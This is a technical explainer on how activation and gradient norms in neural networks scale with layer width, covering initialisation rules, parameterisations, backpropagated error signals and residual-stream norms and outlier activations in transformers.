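# How activation and gradient norms scale with layer width, and how the parameterisation changes the scaling

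## What are activation norms, gradient norms and parameterisations?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and the number of entries in a hidden layer's output is its width. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which computes how the network's error changes with each weight (the gradient) and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

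Engineers often widen networks to make them more capable, which also changes the sizes of the activations and gradients. With the usual random starting weights, the norm (length) of a hidden layer's activation vector grows in proportion to √n, where n is the width. The norm of the error signal sent back through the layers during training stays roughly the same. The gradient norm of a hidden weight matrix is the product of these two norms, so it also grows as √n. How much this growth matters depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for scaling the starting weights, the learning rate and any fixed multipliers as n grows.

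### One network for all the derivations

The simplest deep network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Take one with L hidden layers, all of width n, and write x^0 for the input vector. For each hidden layer l from 1 to L, the forward pass computes

h^l = W^l x^(l−1),  x^l = φ(h^l),

and the last step computes the output

f = W^(L+1) x^L.

The entries of h^l are the pre-activations of layer l, and the entries of x^l are its activations. The function φ acts on each entry separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f are the logits, the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, and W^(L+1) is the readout layer. Yang and Hu (2020) set up their theory on this network in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. Practical networks usually also add a constant, the bias, to each pre-activation,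 but leaving the biases out keeps the algebra short.

The input and output sizes stay fixed while n grows. A classifier for CIFAR-10's small colour images has 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs whether its hidden layers have a hundred units or ten thousand. So W^1 has n rows and 3,072 columns, the readout layer has 10 rows and n columns, and only the matrices in between are n by n. The number of columns is a matrix's fan-in, because each output is a sum of that many terms, and the number of rows is its fan-out. Much of what follows depends on which of these two numbers grows with n.

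Training also needs a loss ℒ, a single number that measures how far f lies from the right answer. Define the error signal of layer l as the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's pre-activations:

δ^l = ∂ℒ/∂h^l.

Entry i of δ^l is the rate at which the loss changes with pre-activation i when everything before it is held fixed. At the output, δ^(L+1) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy loss, the usual choice in classification, this equals the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones.

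Backpropagation computes the remaining error signals from the output towards the input. Suppose pre-activation i in layer l moves a little. Activation i then moves by φ′(hᵢ) times as much, and every pre-activation k of the next layer moves by a further factor Wₖᵢ. Each of those changes the loss at the rate δₖ. Adding up over k gives

δ^l = φ′(h^l) ⊙ (W^(l+1))ᵀ δ^(l+1),

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication and ᵀ means the transpose, the matrix with rows and columns swapped. The same weights therefore carry the signal in both directions, but on the way back the sum runs over the fan-out instead of the fan-in. If the network does have biases, the gradient of layer l's bias vector is exactly δ^l, as the lecture notes of Fleuret, in *Parameter initialization*, set out.

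### The gradient as a product of two vectors

The weight Wᵢⱼ in layer l affects the loss by one route only. It multiplies activation j of the layer below and adds the result to pre-activation i. Raising Wᵢⱼ by a tiny amount ε therefore raises hᵢ by ε times xⱼ, which changes the loss by ε times δᵢxⱼ. So the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is δᵢxⱼ, and stacking these derivatives into a matrix gives

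∂ℒ/∂W^l = δ^l (x^(l−1))ᵀ.

This is an outer product, a column times a row, with one entry for every pair (i, j). Glorot and Bengio (2010) wrote the same formula entry by entry in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*.

The size of this matrix follows at once. Square every entry and add them up. The sum of δᵢ²xⱼ² over all pairs factors into the sum of the δᵢ² times the sum of the xⱼ², and taking the square root gives

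‖∂ℒ/∂W^l‖ = ‖δ^l‖ · ‖x^(l−1)‖.

The Frobenius norm of the gradient δxᵀ exactly equals the length of δ times the length of x, with no assumption about randomness, width or the choice of φ. For example, if δ = (1, 2, 2), of length 3, and x = (3, 4), of length 5, the gradient has rows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (6, 8). Its squared entries add up to 225, so its norm is 15, or 3 times 5.

The equality holds for one training example. In practice an optimiser averages gradients over a batch, and the norm of the average is at most the average of the norms. It can be much smaller if the examples' gradients point in different directions. The single-example formula is still the right place to start, because it splits the question of gradient growth into two easier ones, about the norm of the activations and the norm of the error signal.

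### Which norm?

Statements about growth with width are easy to misread, because authors measure size in different ways. Four measures cover nearly everything in this literature.

- The Euclidean norm of a vector is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. "Activation norm" means the Euclidean norm of x^l for one input.
- The root-mean-square (RMS) size is the typical size of one entry: the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. A vector of 10,000 entries, all equal to 1, has an RMS size of 1 and a Euclidean norm of 100.
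- The Frobenius norm treats a matrix as one long vector and takes its length. "Gradient norm" means this one unless another is named.
- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector.

The 2-by-2 matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has squared entries that sum to 50, so its Frobenius norm is √50, about 7.07. Dividing by √4, because the matrix has four entries, gives an RMS size of about 3.54. The matrix stretches vectors most in the direction (1, 1), and it maps (1, 1) to (3, 9). The length grows from √2 to √90, a factor of √45, so the spectral norm is about 6.71.

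The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. The two are equal for an outer product of two vectors, which can stretch only one direction, so the single-example gradient has the same norm by either measure. For a large random matrix they come far apart. As Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, recall from random matrix theory, a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation σ has a spectral norm of about σ(√fan-in + √fan-out). Put σ = 1/√n in an n-by-n matrix, which is roughly how a hidden layer starts out, and the three measures go three different ways:

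| Width n | RMS entry size | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | about 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | about 2 |

The entries shrink tenfold, the Frobenius norm grows tenfold, and the spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector, hardly changes. So whether the weights grow or shrink with width depends on the measure.

How a gradient scales also depends on whether we measure its entries or its Frobenius norm. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists the gradient of a hidden matrix under the standard parameterisation as scaling like 1/√n, which is the size of a single entry. An n-by-n matrix has n² entries, so its Frobenius norm is n times the RMS size, which scales like √n. As the width n grows, the gradient's entries therefore shrink while its Frobenius norm grows.

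Another common variant of the operator norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can multiply the RMS size of a vector. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and measures vectors by RMS size. This norm equals the spectral norm times √(fan-in/fan-out), a factor that is 1 for the square hidden matrices but grows as √n for the readout layer.

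### A parameterisation is a rule, not a setting

The weight variance at a single width does not determine a network's parameterisation. Suppose a network of width 256 has hidden weights initialised with variance 1/256. The rule for width n could be 1/n, 1/256 at every width, or 256/n². All three rules give 1/256 at width 256, but at width 512 they give 1/512, 1/256 and 1/1,024.

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines a parameterisation as a rule for changing the hyperparameters (the settings that training does not learn) as the width changes. The rule need not fix their values at any particular width. For example, it would be "halve the variance when the fan-in doubles" rather than "set the variance to 1/fan-in". Two parameterisations can therefore have the same hyperparameter values at one width and still lead to very different networks at other widths.

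Yang and Hu define a parameterisation by three exponents, a, b and c, applied to the layer width n. Each layer uses the matrix W = n^(−a) w, where training updates w and the multiplier n^(−a) stays fixed. The entries of w start as independent Gaussians with variance n^(−2b), and the learning rate is proportional to n^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ from layer to layer.

The multiplier affects training, even though halving it and doubling w leaves the output unchanged. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is n^(−a) times the gradient with respect to W. With a = 1/2, the gradient norm measured on w is therefore smaller by a factor of √n, although the network computes the same function at the start. A step of plain gradient descent on w moves W by n^(−2a) times as much as a step taken directly on W with the same learning rate. How a gradient norm scales with width therefore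 depends on the parameterisation as well as on the network.

### Where the standard rule came from

The standard parameterisation grew out of attempts to train deeper networks, and width was not its originators' main concern. Each pre-activation is a sum of fan-in terms. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variances of the terms add, so a weight variance of 1/fan-in stops the sum from growing with the number of terms. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) recommended this scale, which is still called LeCun initialisation. Everett and colleagues trace the standard parameterisation back to Radford Neal's 1996 work.

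By 2010 a common recipe drew each weight uniformly between −1/√fan-in and 1/√fan-in, which gives a variance of 1/(3·fan-in), a third of LeCun's value. Glorot and Bengio showed that, in layers that behave almost linearly, this smaller variance makes the error signal shrink at every layer in the backward pass. They wanted a variance of 1/fan-in for the forward pass and 1/fan-out for the backward pass, and compromised on 2/(fan-in + fan-out). In their networks, which had a thousand units per hidden layer, the new recipe raised the average factor by which a layer scaled its input from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

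*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) adapted the argument to ReLU. Because ReLU zeroes the negative half of its inputs, it halves their mean square, and doubling the weight variance to 2/fan-in compensates. Without this correction, the factor of two compounds with depth. A 22-layer network converged with either initialisation, but a 30-layer one stalled with Glorot and Bengio's and trained with the new one.

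The constants 1/3, 1 and 2 do not affect how the variance scales with width, since all three rules shrink it in proportion to 1/fan-in. Glorot and Bengio's compromise changes the scaling, but only where fan-in and fan-out differ. The input layer has a fixed fan-in and a fan-out of n, so its variance falls towards zero as n grows, and Yang and Hu point out that its pre-activations vanish too. Their objection applies to TensorFlow, a software library that used the compromise by default. PyTorch, another widely used library, initialises its linear layers with the uniform recipe that Glorot and Bengio criticised, through a function named after Kaiming He. The variance under this recipe still scales as 1/fan-in, so it counts as standard.

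### What "standard" means, and to whom

Authors broadly agree on the initial variance but disagree on the learning rate, which determines whether training stays stable as width grows.

| Source | Learning rate under "standard" |
|---|---|
| Yang and Hu | one rate for all layers, the same at every width |
| Yang and colleagues | one rate for all layers, the same at every width |
| Haas and colleagues | one rate for all layers, retuned at each width |
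| Everett and colleagues | not part of the name; chosen separately, sometimes per layer |

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) build a factor of 1/n into the learning rate, and note that other authors do not. So when they describe a standard network's best learning rate as levelling off with width, the rate the optimiser applies is falling as 1/n.

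These differences can turn a true statement into a false one. Yang and Hu call the learning rate of the standard parameterisation too large for wide networks, which is true if it isn't lowered as n grows. Haas and colleagues study networks where it is lowered, and describe that as the dominant practice for large models. Everett and colleagues report that a version of standard parameterisation outperforms the maximal update parameterisation, but that version gives different layers different learning-rate exponents, and most authors would not call it standard.

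In the rest of this report, standard parameterisation (SP) means an initial weight variance proportional to 1/fan-in, no multipliers, and one learning rate for all layers, which the user may retune at each width. The variance is then constant in the input layer, whose fan-in never changes, and proportional to 1/n in the hidden and readout layers, where n is the width. Results that depend on holding the learning rate fixed as the width grows are labelled as such. Θ(·) means "scales in proportion to, up to constants", so a Θ(1) quantity does not scale with width. In all such statements, the depth, the data and the number of training steps stay fixed as n grows.

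## Why does the activation norm grow as the square root of width?

At the start of training, a hidden layer of width n has n activations, and their typical size does not depend on n. A vector of n entries of typical size 1 has length √n, so the norm grows as √n. The fixed entry size needs a derivation, since each pre-activation is a sum of n terms.

### The variance of one pre-activation

Take pre-activation i of a hidden layer, hᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, where the sum runs over the n activations of the layer below. The initial weights are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n. They are also independent of x, which depends only on the weights of earlier layers. Hold x fixed. Each term Wᵢⱼxⱼ then has mean zero and variance xⱼ²/n, and the variances of independent terms add:

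Var(hᵢ) = (1/n) Σⱼ xⱼ² = ‖x‖²/n.

The right-hand side is the mean square of the activations in the layer below. If they have an RMS size of 1, so do the pre-activations, at any width. With a weight variance of 1 instead of 1/n, hᵢ would have a standard deviation of √n rather than n, because terms of random sign partly cancel. He et al. also assumed in their version of this argument that the activations are independent of one another, but this is unnecessary when x is held fixed.

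The layer has n pre-activations, each with an expected square of ‖x‖²/n, so the expected squared length of h is ‖x‖². An n-by-n matrix with weight variance 1/n therefore leaves the length of a vector unchanged on average, so the growth with width must come from the first layer. There the fan-in is fixed, at 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images, and each pre-activation has the RMS size of the input. Widening the layer adds entries of the same size, so the norm grows as √n.

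In every layer, a random matrix whose entries have standard deviation σ multiplies the length of a vector by about σ√fan-out. Yang and colleagues use this standard result in their work on the spectral norm. With σ = 1/√fan-in, the factor is √(n/3,072) for the first layer, 1 for a hidden layer, and √(10/n) for a readout layer with ten outputs.

### What the nonlinearity does

So far the calculation has left out φ. In a wide layer each pre-activation is a sum of many small independent terms, so the pre-activations have a nearly Gaussian distribution, and an average over units becomes an average over a Gaussian variable. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, used this to follow q^l = ‖h^l‖²/n, the mean square of the pre-activations in layer l. For weights of variance σ_w²/fan-in and biases of variance σ_b², they found

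q^l = σ_w² · E[φ(√q^(l−1) · z)²] + σ_b²,

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and E is the average over it. The recursion starts from q^1 = σ_w² q^0 + σ_b², where q^0 is the mean square of the input. The width n appears nowhere in it. So for any φ, the norm of the pre-activations is √n times a number that depends on the depth, the input and the choice of φ, but not on the width.

For ReLU without biases, the average is q/2 and the recursion becomes q^l = (σ_w²/2) q^(l−1). With σ_w² = 1, the vector is 32 times shorter after ten layers at any width. He and colleagues' σ_w² = 2 prevents this shrinkage. For a ReLU with slope a for negative inputs, the factor 1/2 becomes (1 + a²)/2, which equals 1 when a = 1 and the layer is linear.

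The recursion for tanh has no such simple factor. Poole and colleagues found that, without biases, a σ_w below 1 shrinks every input towards zero, while a σ_w above 1 expands short vectors and contracts long ones until q settles at a fixed value. The length often settled within about four layers, and simulated networks of 1,000 units matched the formula well. A ReLU network instead carries the scale of its input through to the output. He and colleagues warned that pixel values between −128 and 128 could overflow the final softmax, so they used smaller weights in the last layers.

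### Widths of 1,024 and 4,096

In a ReLU network with weight variance 2/fan-in in every layer and an input of 3,072 numbers with an RMS size of 1, the pre-activations have a mean square of 2, which ReLU halves to 1.

| | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 55 | 55 |
| Length of the pre-activations | 45 | 91 |
| Length of the activations | 32 | 64 |
| RMS size of the activations | 1 | 1 |
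| Length of the ten logits | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Quadrupling the width doubles the norm of the activation vector but doesn't change the typical size of its entries. The norm of the logits doesn't grow with width, because there are always ten logits and the 1/n weight variance keeps each one, a sum of n terms, at order one. The same is true of any layer of fixed size, so a 64-unit bottleneck keeps an activation norm of about 8 as the other layers widen.

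### How close a single network comes to √n

These figures are typical values over random draws of the weights. If the weights are Gaussian and x is fixed, the squared length of h is a sum of n independent squares, and the standard deviation of the length is about 1/√(2n) of its mean, or 2.2% at width 1,024 and 1.1% at width 4,096. With ReLU, the length varies somewhat more, by 3.5% and 1.7%, because about half of the activations are zero.

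The deviations compound with depth because each layer's activation length depends on the length the layer below produced. After ten ReLU layers of width 1,024, the spread is about 11%. Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, proved that in a fully connected ReLU network the variance of the squared lengths across layers is exponential in the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers, which is depth divided by width when the width is constant. They tested this by measuring how many passes through a handwritten-digit dataset networks needed to reach 20% accuracy. Networks with alternating widths of 30 and 10 have the same sum as networks of constant width 15, and at each depth both started learning about equally fast. Networks of constant width 20 started faster. The √n law is therefore a good guide to an individual network only when its width is much larger than its depth.

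### Why designers want entries of order one

A designer could instead choose the weights so that every activation vector has length 1 at any width. At width 4,096 its entries would then have a typical size of 1/64, or about 0.016. The tanh of 0.016 differs from 0.016 by less than one part in ten thousand, so a tanh layer would be almost exactly linear. A stack of linear layers only computes another linear map, so the network would gain little from its depth. Weights of variance 1 would instead make the entries grow with width. At width 4,096 the inputs to tanh would have a typical size of 64, where the function is flat and its derivative is close to zero.

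Yang and colleagues give the same reason for order-one entries, that activation functions are built to take order-one inputs and return order-one outputs. The argument is weaker for ReLU, because multiplying its input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. In a ReLU network without biases, larger readout weights can therefore offset small activations. The scale does matter if the network has biases of a fixed size, or if it uses the smooth variants of ReLU found in most language models, which curve near zero.

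### Transformers fix the norm by construction

Large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector of n numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word). Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, alternate with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each block computes an update from the stream and adds it back.

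Most current models normalise the vector before a block reads it. The usual operation, RMSNorm, is

RMSNorm(h) = √n · h/‖h‖,

and its output has length exactly √n. An older version, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the entries first. With either, the √n norm no longer depends on random weights. It holds for every token and at every step of training. A learned gain then multiplies each entry, so the actual length is √n times a typical gain. In 16 language models, according to *LayerRoPE* (2026), these gains change systematically with depth, and about 99% of the entries follow a shared path from layer to layer.

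Some vectors inside an attention block have a fixed size. Attention works in parallel units called heads, and each head maps the stream to a query vector with far fewer entries. The baseline 7-billion-parameter model in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) has 32 heads, each with a 128-entry query vector. If a wider version adds heads of the same size, the norm of each query vector at initialisation stays at about √128, or 11.

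The derivation also fails for the embedding layer, which supplies the first vector of the stream, but for a different reason. The layer looks up one stored vector per token. Written as a matrix product, its input is a 1 in one position and zeros everywhere else, so the sum over the fan-in has only one non-zero term. The fan-in is the vocabulary size, so a variance of 1/fan-in would make the entries needlessly small, with a typical size of 0.006 for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. Entries of order one require a constant variance. The embedding vector's norm grows as √n with either variance, because the vocabulary does not grow with the width.

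### Residual connections add growth with depth

Suppose the residual stream starts with length √n, and each block adds an update of length √n in an independent random direction. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add, and after l updates the stream has length √(1+l) · √n. Figliolia and Millidge derive this formula in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) contains a similar argument. If the updates point partly along the stream, the length grows faster, at most linearly in l. Figliolia and Millidge expect this early in training, because each block computes its update from the stream.

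Normalisation stops the updates from growing with the stream. Without it, a block whose output is as long as its input doubles the squared length of the stream, so 24 blocks multiply the length by 4,096, compared with 5 with normalisation.

Multiplying each update by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, removes the growth. Each block then adds n/L to the squared length, so the L blocks together raise it from n to 2n, and the final length is √(2n) at any depth. *Tensor Programs VI* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses this scaling for blocks with a single weight matrix. The scaling relies on the updates being independent at initialisation. Hanin and Rolnick analysed blocks that end in a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, so the updates tend to have positive dot products with one another. For these blocks, the mean squared length grows exponentially with the sum of the multipliers. That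 sum is √L when each multiplier is 1/√L, so these blocks need multipliers of 1/L, which keep the sum at 1.

### Norms in trained language models

The residual-stream norm still grows with depth after training. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that it increases 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base over the range of layers analysed. Figliolia and Millidge trained standard transformers alongside a design that stores the stream's norm in a separate variable and makes each update perpendicular to the stream. With 18 layers, the norm was about 120 times larger in the standard transformer than in the other design.

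Later blocks have less effect when the residual stream's norm is large, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of the updates relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. Figliolia and Millidge's alternative to the standard design reached a lower training loss at all five depths they tried, with the widest gap in the deepest models.

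Activation norms in trained models also concentrate around their mean, though less tightly than the norms of random vectors. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured seven models with widths from 2,304 to 8,192 on 40 prompts each. The norm varied across prompts by 2% to 4% of its mean, and in a fit across models this spread shrank as width to the power −0.50 ± 0.18. The exponent matches the 1/√(2n) formula, but the spread was 2.3 to 3.2 times the formula's value, as if each vector had only a fifth to a tenth as many independent entries as its width. The fit covers only a few models, which differ in many ways besides width.

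### When a few entries carry the norm

In trained transformers, the entries of the residual stream often differ greatly in size. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, recorded the largest activations in recent open models on 5,000 texts. They used a common definition of a massive activation as an entry that is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median entry of the same vector. Twenty of the 24 models in their main comparison had at least one.

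For example, Qwen3-8B has a width of 4,096, and in the vector containing its largest activation, the median entry has a size of 3.1 and the largest is 17,664. If every entry were ordinary, the vector would have a length of about 300. The outlier contributes thousands of times more to the squared length than all the ordinary entries together. RMSNorm then scales the vector to length √4,096 = 64, which shrinks the ordinary entries to around 0.02. The norm is still √n and the RMS size is still 1, but almost no entry is of order one.

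These outliers appear almost only on the first token of a text and on delimiters such as full stops. In each of the seven models that Sun and colleagues probed, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced outliers when placed first. Sun and colleagues also found that one or two early blocks add the outliers to the stream, later blocks carry them along, and a few blocks near the end cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds them and the 62nd removes them.

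Measurements of the same model can therefore disagree. Llama 3 8B is one of those seven, yet *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that its largest activations are only 30 to 40, compared with about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is probably because the paper's measurements left out the first token.

Whether a model needs the outliers is in dispute. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for their output. The outliers reappeared inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that they serve a function. Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation instead. The largest activation in their baseline was 3,818. Adding a second RMSNorm at each block's output cut this to 520, and normalising only the queries and keys instead cut it to 92. Both models predicted text slightly better than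 the baseline. So the outliers may serve a function in the usual design, but a model can do without them.

The size of massive activations also depends on the training recipe. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, keeps them smaller. Without it, Sun and colleagues' baseline reached 12,275. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, varied the strength of weight decay and found that the peak size scaled roughly as one over the square root of that strength. They point out that a large residual stream does almost no harm in the forward pass, because normalisation means the next block receives only the direction of the vector.

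The largest entry does not follow a √n law. Chen and colleagues found that it rises with model size within most model families, for example from 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 30,848 in Qwen2.5-32B. But it differs widely between families at similar sizes, reaching 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B and staying below 2,000 in Qwen3.5-27B.

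## Does the error signal keep the same norm from layer to layer?

At initialisation, the error signal keeps about the same norm on average from one hidden layer to the next, whatever their widths, as long as the weight variance suits the activation function. The norm of the activation vector, by contrast, grows with the layer's width. The two differ because the standard rule sets the weight variance from the fan-in, not the fan-out.

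### One step backwards

Backpropagation computes δ^l = φ′(h^l) ⊙ (W^(l+1))ᵀ δ^(l+1). Let layer l have n_l units, and give the weights between it and the next layer a variance of σ²/n_l, where σ² is a constant such as 1 or 2. Hold δ^(l+1) fixed and treat the weights as independent of it, an assumption that needs its own check below. Entry j of Wᵀδ is the sum of Wₖⱼδₖ over the units k of layer l+1. Its mean is zero and its variance is

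(σ²/n_l) Σₖ δₖ² = (σ²/n_l) ‖δ^(l+1)‖².

The vector has n_l such entries, so its expected squared length is σ²‖δ^(l+1)‖², and the width has cancelled. The nonlinearity then multiplies each entry by φ′(hⱼ), which multiplies the expected square by the average of φ′(h)². Together,

E‖δ^l‖² = χ ‖δ^(l+1)‖², with χ = σ² E[φ′(h)²].

χ does not depend on the width of either layer. The slope of ReLU is 1 for positive pre-activations and 0 for negative ones, so the average squared slope is 1/2 and χ = σ²/2. He initialisation sets σ² = 2, which gives χ = 1.

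*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) derives the same recursion for a single entry, whose mean square changes by a factor of χ · n_(l+1)/n_l from layer l+1 to layer l. A wider layer spreads the same length over more entries, so each entry is smaller. Even in a very wide layer, the entries are usually not Gaussian, because each is multiplied by φ′, which for ReLU makes half of them exactly zero.

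### Fan-in and fan-out

In the forward pass, a random weight matrix multiplies the length of a vector by about σ√fan-out, where σ is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries. The backward pass uses the transpose, so the factor is about σ√fan-in. If the entries have variance 1/fan-in, the factor is about √(fan-out/fan-in) in the forward pass and about 1 in the backward pass.

| Weight variance | Forward pass | Backward pass |
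|---|---|---|
| 1/fan-in | keeps the entry size | keeps the length |
| 1/fan-out | keeps the length | keeps the entry size |

Suppose a layer of 1,024 units feeds a layer of 4,096. Under the fan-in rule, the norm of the activation vector doubles in the forward pass. In the backward pass, an error signal of norm 1 keeps that norm, but the size of its typical entry doubles from 1/64 to 1/32.

He and colleagues derived both rules, with an extra factor of 2 for ReLU. They tracked entry sizes, so their backward condition is a variance of 2/fan-out. They noted that either rule alone is enough, because the mismatches between neighbouring layers cancel and leave only the ratio of the widths at the two ends. In one of their examples, a ten-layer convolutional network (a network that slides small filters across an image) has filter counts that rise from 64 to 512. The fan-out rule would shrink the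 mean square of its activations by a factor of 8 over the whole network. The fan-in rule would make the mean square of the error entries 8 times larger at the bottom than at the top. Neither factor compounds with depth, and all of their models converged with either rule.

That argument covers adding layers at ordinary widths. If n grows while the input and output sizes stay fixed, the width ratios at the first and last layers grow too. With the fan-out rule in every layer, the activations would keep the length of the input at any width. The √n growth would move to the error signal, which would grow by a factor of √(n/10) at a ten-class readout.

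### What sets the starting value

The recursion starts at the output, where δ^(L+1) for cross-entropy loss is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Its length never exceeds √2. If a ten-class network initially gives every class a probability of 0.1, the vector has nine entries of 0.1 and one of −0.9, so its length is 0.95. For a language model that initially gives 32,000 tokens equal probabilities, the length is almost exactly 1. This starting length therefore depends very little on the number of outputs, and not at all on the width.

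The signal next passes back through the readout layer. The readout weights have variance σ²/n and the last hidden layer has n entries, so the same cancellation applies. In a ReLU network with variance 2/fan-in throughout, the error signal then looks like this:

| | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Length at the logits | about 1 | about 1 |
| Length at every hidden layer | about 1 | about 1 |
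| RMS entry size at every hidden layer | 0.031 | 0.016 |

These lengths depend on the readout weights having variance proportional to 1/n. If the variance were 1, the error signal reaching the hidden layers would have length √n, and if it were 1/n², as in the maximal update parameterisation, the length would be 1/√n. The hidden layers preserve this length, so the readout layer determines how every error signal below it scales with width.

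For squared-error loss, the starting value δ^(L+1) is proportional to the logits minus the targets. Under the standard parameterisation the logits are Θ(1), so δ^(L+1) is too. McGreivy notes in *Myths about exploding gradients* that oversized weights inflate the starting value under squared error but not under cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, huge logits put nearly all of the probability on one class, so the starting vector has at most two sizeable entries and its length is close to 0 or √2.

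### When χ is not 1

If χ is not 1, the error signal's norm still scales the same way with width, but it changes exponentially with depth. After k layers the error signal is χ^(k/2) times its starting length, a factor that doesn't contain n. A ReLU network with σ² = 1 has χ = 1/2, so ten layers make the error signal 32 times shorter, and they shrink the activations by the same factor. He and colleagues give a more extreme ten-layer example, with a fixed weight standard deviation of 0.01. The gradient that reaches the second layer is about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule, which they suggest may be why other researchers had seen vanishing gradients in such networks.

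For tanh, χ also depends on the size of the pre-activations, because the slope is 1 at zero and nearly 0 for large inputs. Schoenholz and colleagues evaluated χ at the size where the pre-activations settle after a few layers. The same χ determines how the difference between two almost identical inputs changes with depth, since the matrices that carry a small difference forward are the transposes of the ones that carry the error back. The difference shrinks toward zero and the gradients vanish if χ is below 1, while both grow with depth if χ is above 1. Researchers call χ = 1 the edge of chaos.

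Schoenholz and colleagues tested this on random networks with 240 layers of 300 units. They computed the gradient of a cross-entropy loss on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with respect to each weight matrix, with σ² between 1 and 4. The gradient norm changed exponentially from layer to layer over many orders of magnitude. The rate agreed well with the predicted χ except near χ = 1, where they attributed the deviations mainly to the networks' finite size. They also trained networks of 10 to 300 layers. When χ was below 1, training worked up to a depth of about 6/|ln χ| layers, or about 57 layers for χ = 0.9.

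A stable error signal is not enough for training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can destroy the similarity between the signals of related inputs even when the gradient norm stays stable near the edge of chaos. When Schoenholz and colleagues dropped 1% of the units, the maximum trainable depth fell to about 100 layers.

McGreivy measured the error signal more directly, through the bias gradients, which equal δ for a single example. The test used a five-layer ReLU network with 64 hidden units and one batch of MNIST images. McGreivy multiplied He and colleagues' initial weight scale by a gain between 0.01 and 100. The bias gradients grew from layer to layer in the backward pass when the gain was above 1 and shrank when it was below 1. The weight gradients stayed level across layers because opposite changes in the activations cancelled the effect.

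In a ten-layer version, tanh networks with a gain above 1 also had exploding bias gradients, although the growth was slower than with ReLU. The formula for χ explains this result, even though many textbooks teach that tanh makes gradients vanish. When σ is large, most tanh units saturate, and the fraction that still has a sizeable slope falls as 1/σ. The average of φ′(h)² therefore also falls as 1/σ. Since χ is this average multiplied by σ², it grows roughly as 0.53σ. At σ = 10, χ is about 5 for tanh and 50 for ReLU.

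### The same weights in both directions

The derivation treated W as independent of the error signal δ it multiplies. This cannot be exactly right, because δ depends on h = Wx. He and colleagues assumed independence, and Schoenholz and colleagues adopted it explicitly as an approximation. Later authors call it the gradient independence assumption.

A short calculation shows how much it can matter. The forward pass reveals only what W does to one direction, x. In the n − 1 directions perpendicular to x, W is as random as before. For Gaussian weights this is exact, and it splits the backward vector into two parts:

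Wᵀδ = (h·δ/‖x‖²) x + a fresh random part.

The fresh part has the length that the recursion predicts, and the other part has length |h·δ|/‖x‖. If δ points in a random direction relative to h, |h·δ| is about ‖h‖‖δ‖/√n, so the other part is about 1/√n as long as the fresh part, or under 2% at width 4,096. If δ points along h, the two parts are about equally long and the assumption fails.

Whether δ lines up with h depends mainly on the readout layer. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) proved that the assumption gives the right infinite-width limit if the readout weights are independent of all the other weights, have mean zero, and appear nowhere else in the network. Random readout signs give δ random signs relative to everything the forward pass computed, so the correlation between W and its transpose averages out. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks.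 The limits Yang computed for several architectures agreed with simulated networks at widths from 64 to 8,192. Yang's *Tensor Programs III*, also from 2020, derives the assumption another way, by showing that the activations of a random network become independent of its weights as the width grows, in a sense borrowed from random matrix theory.

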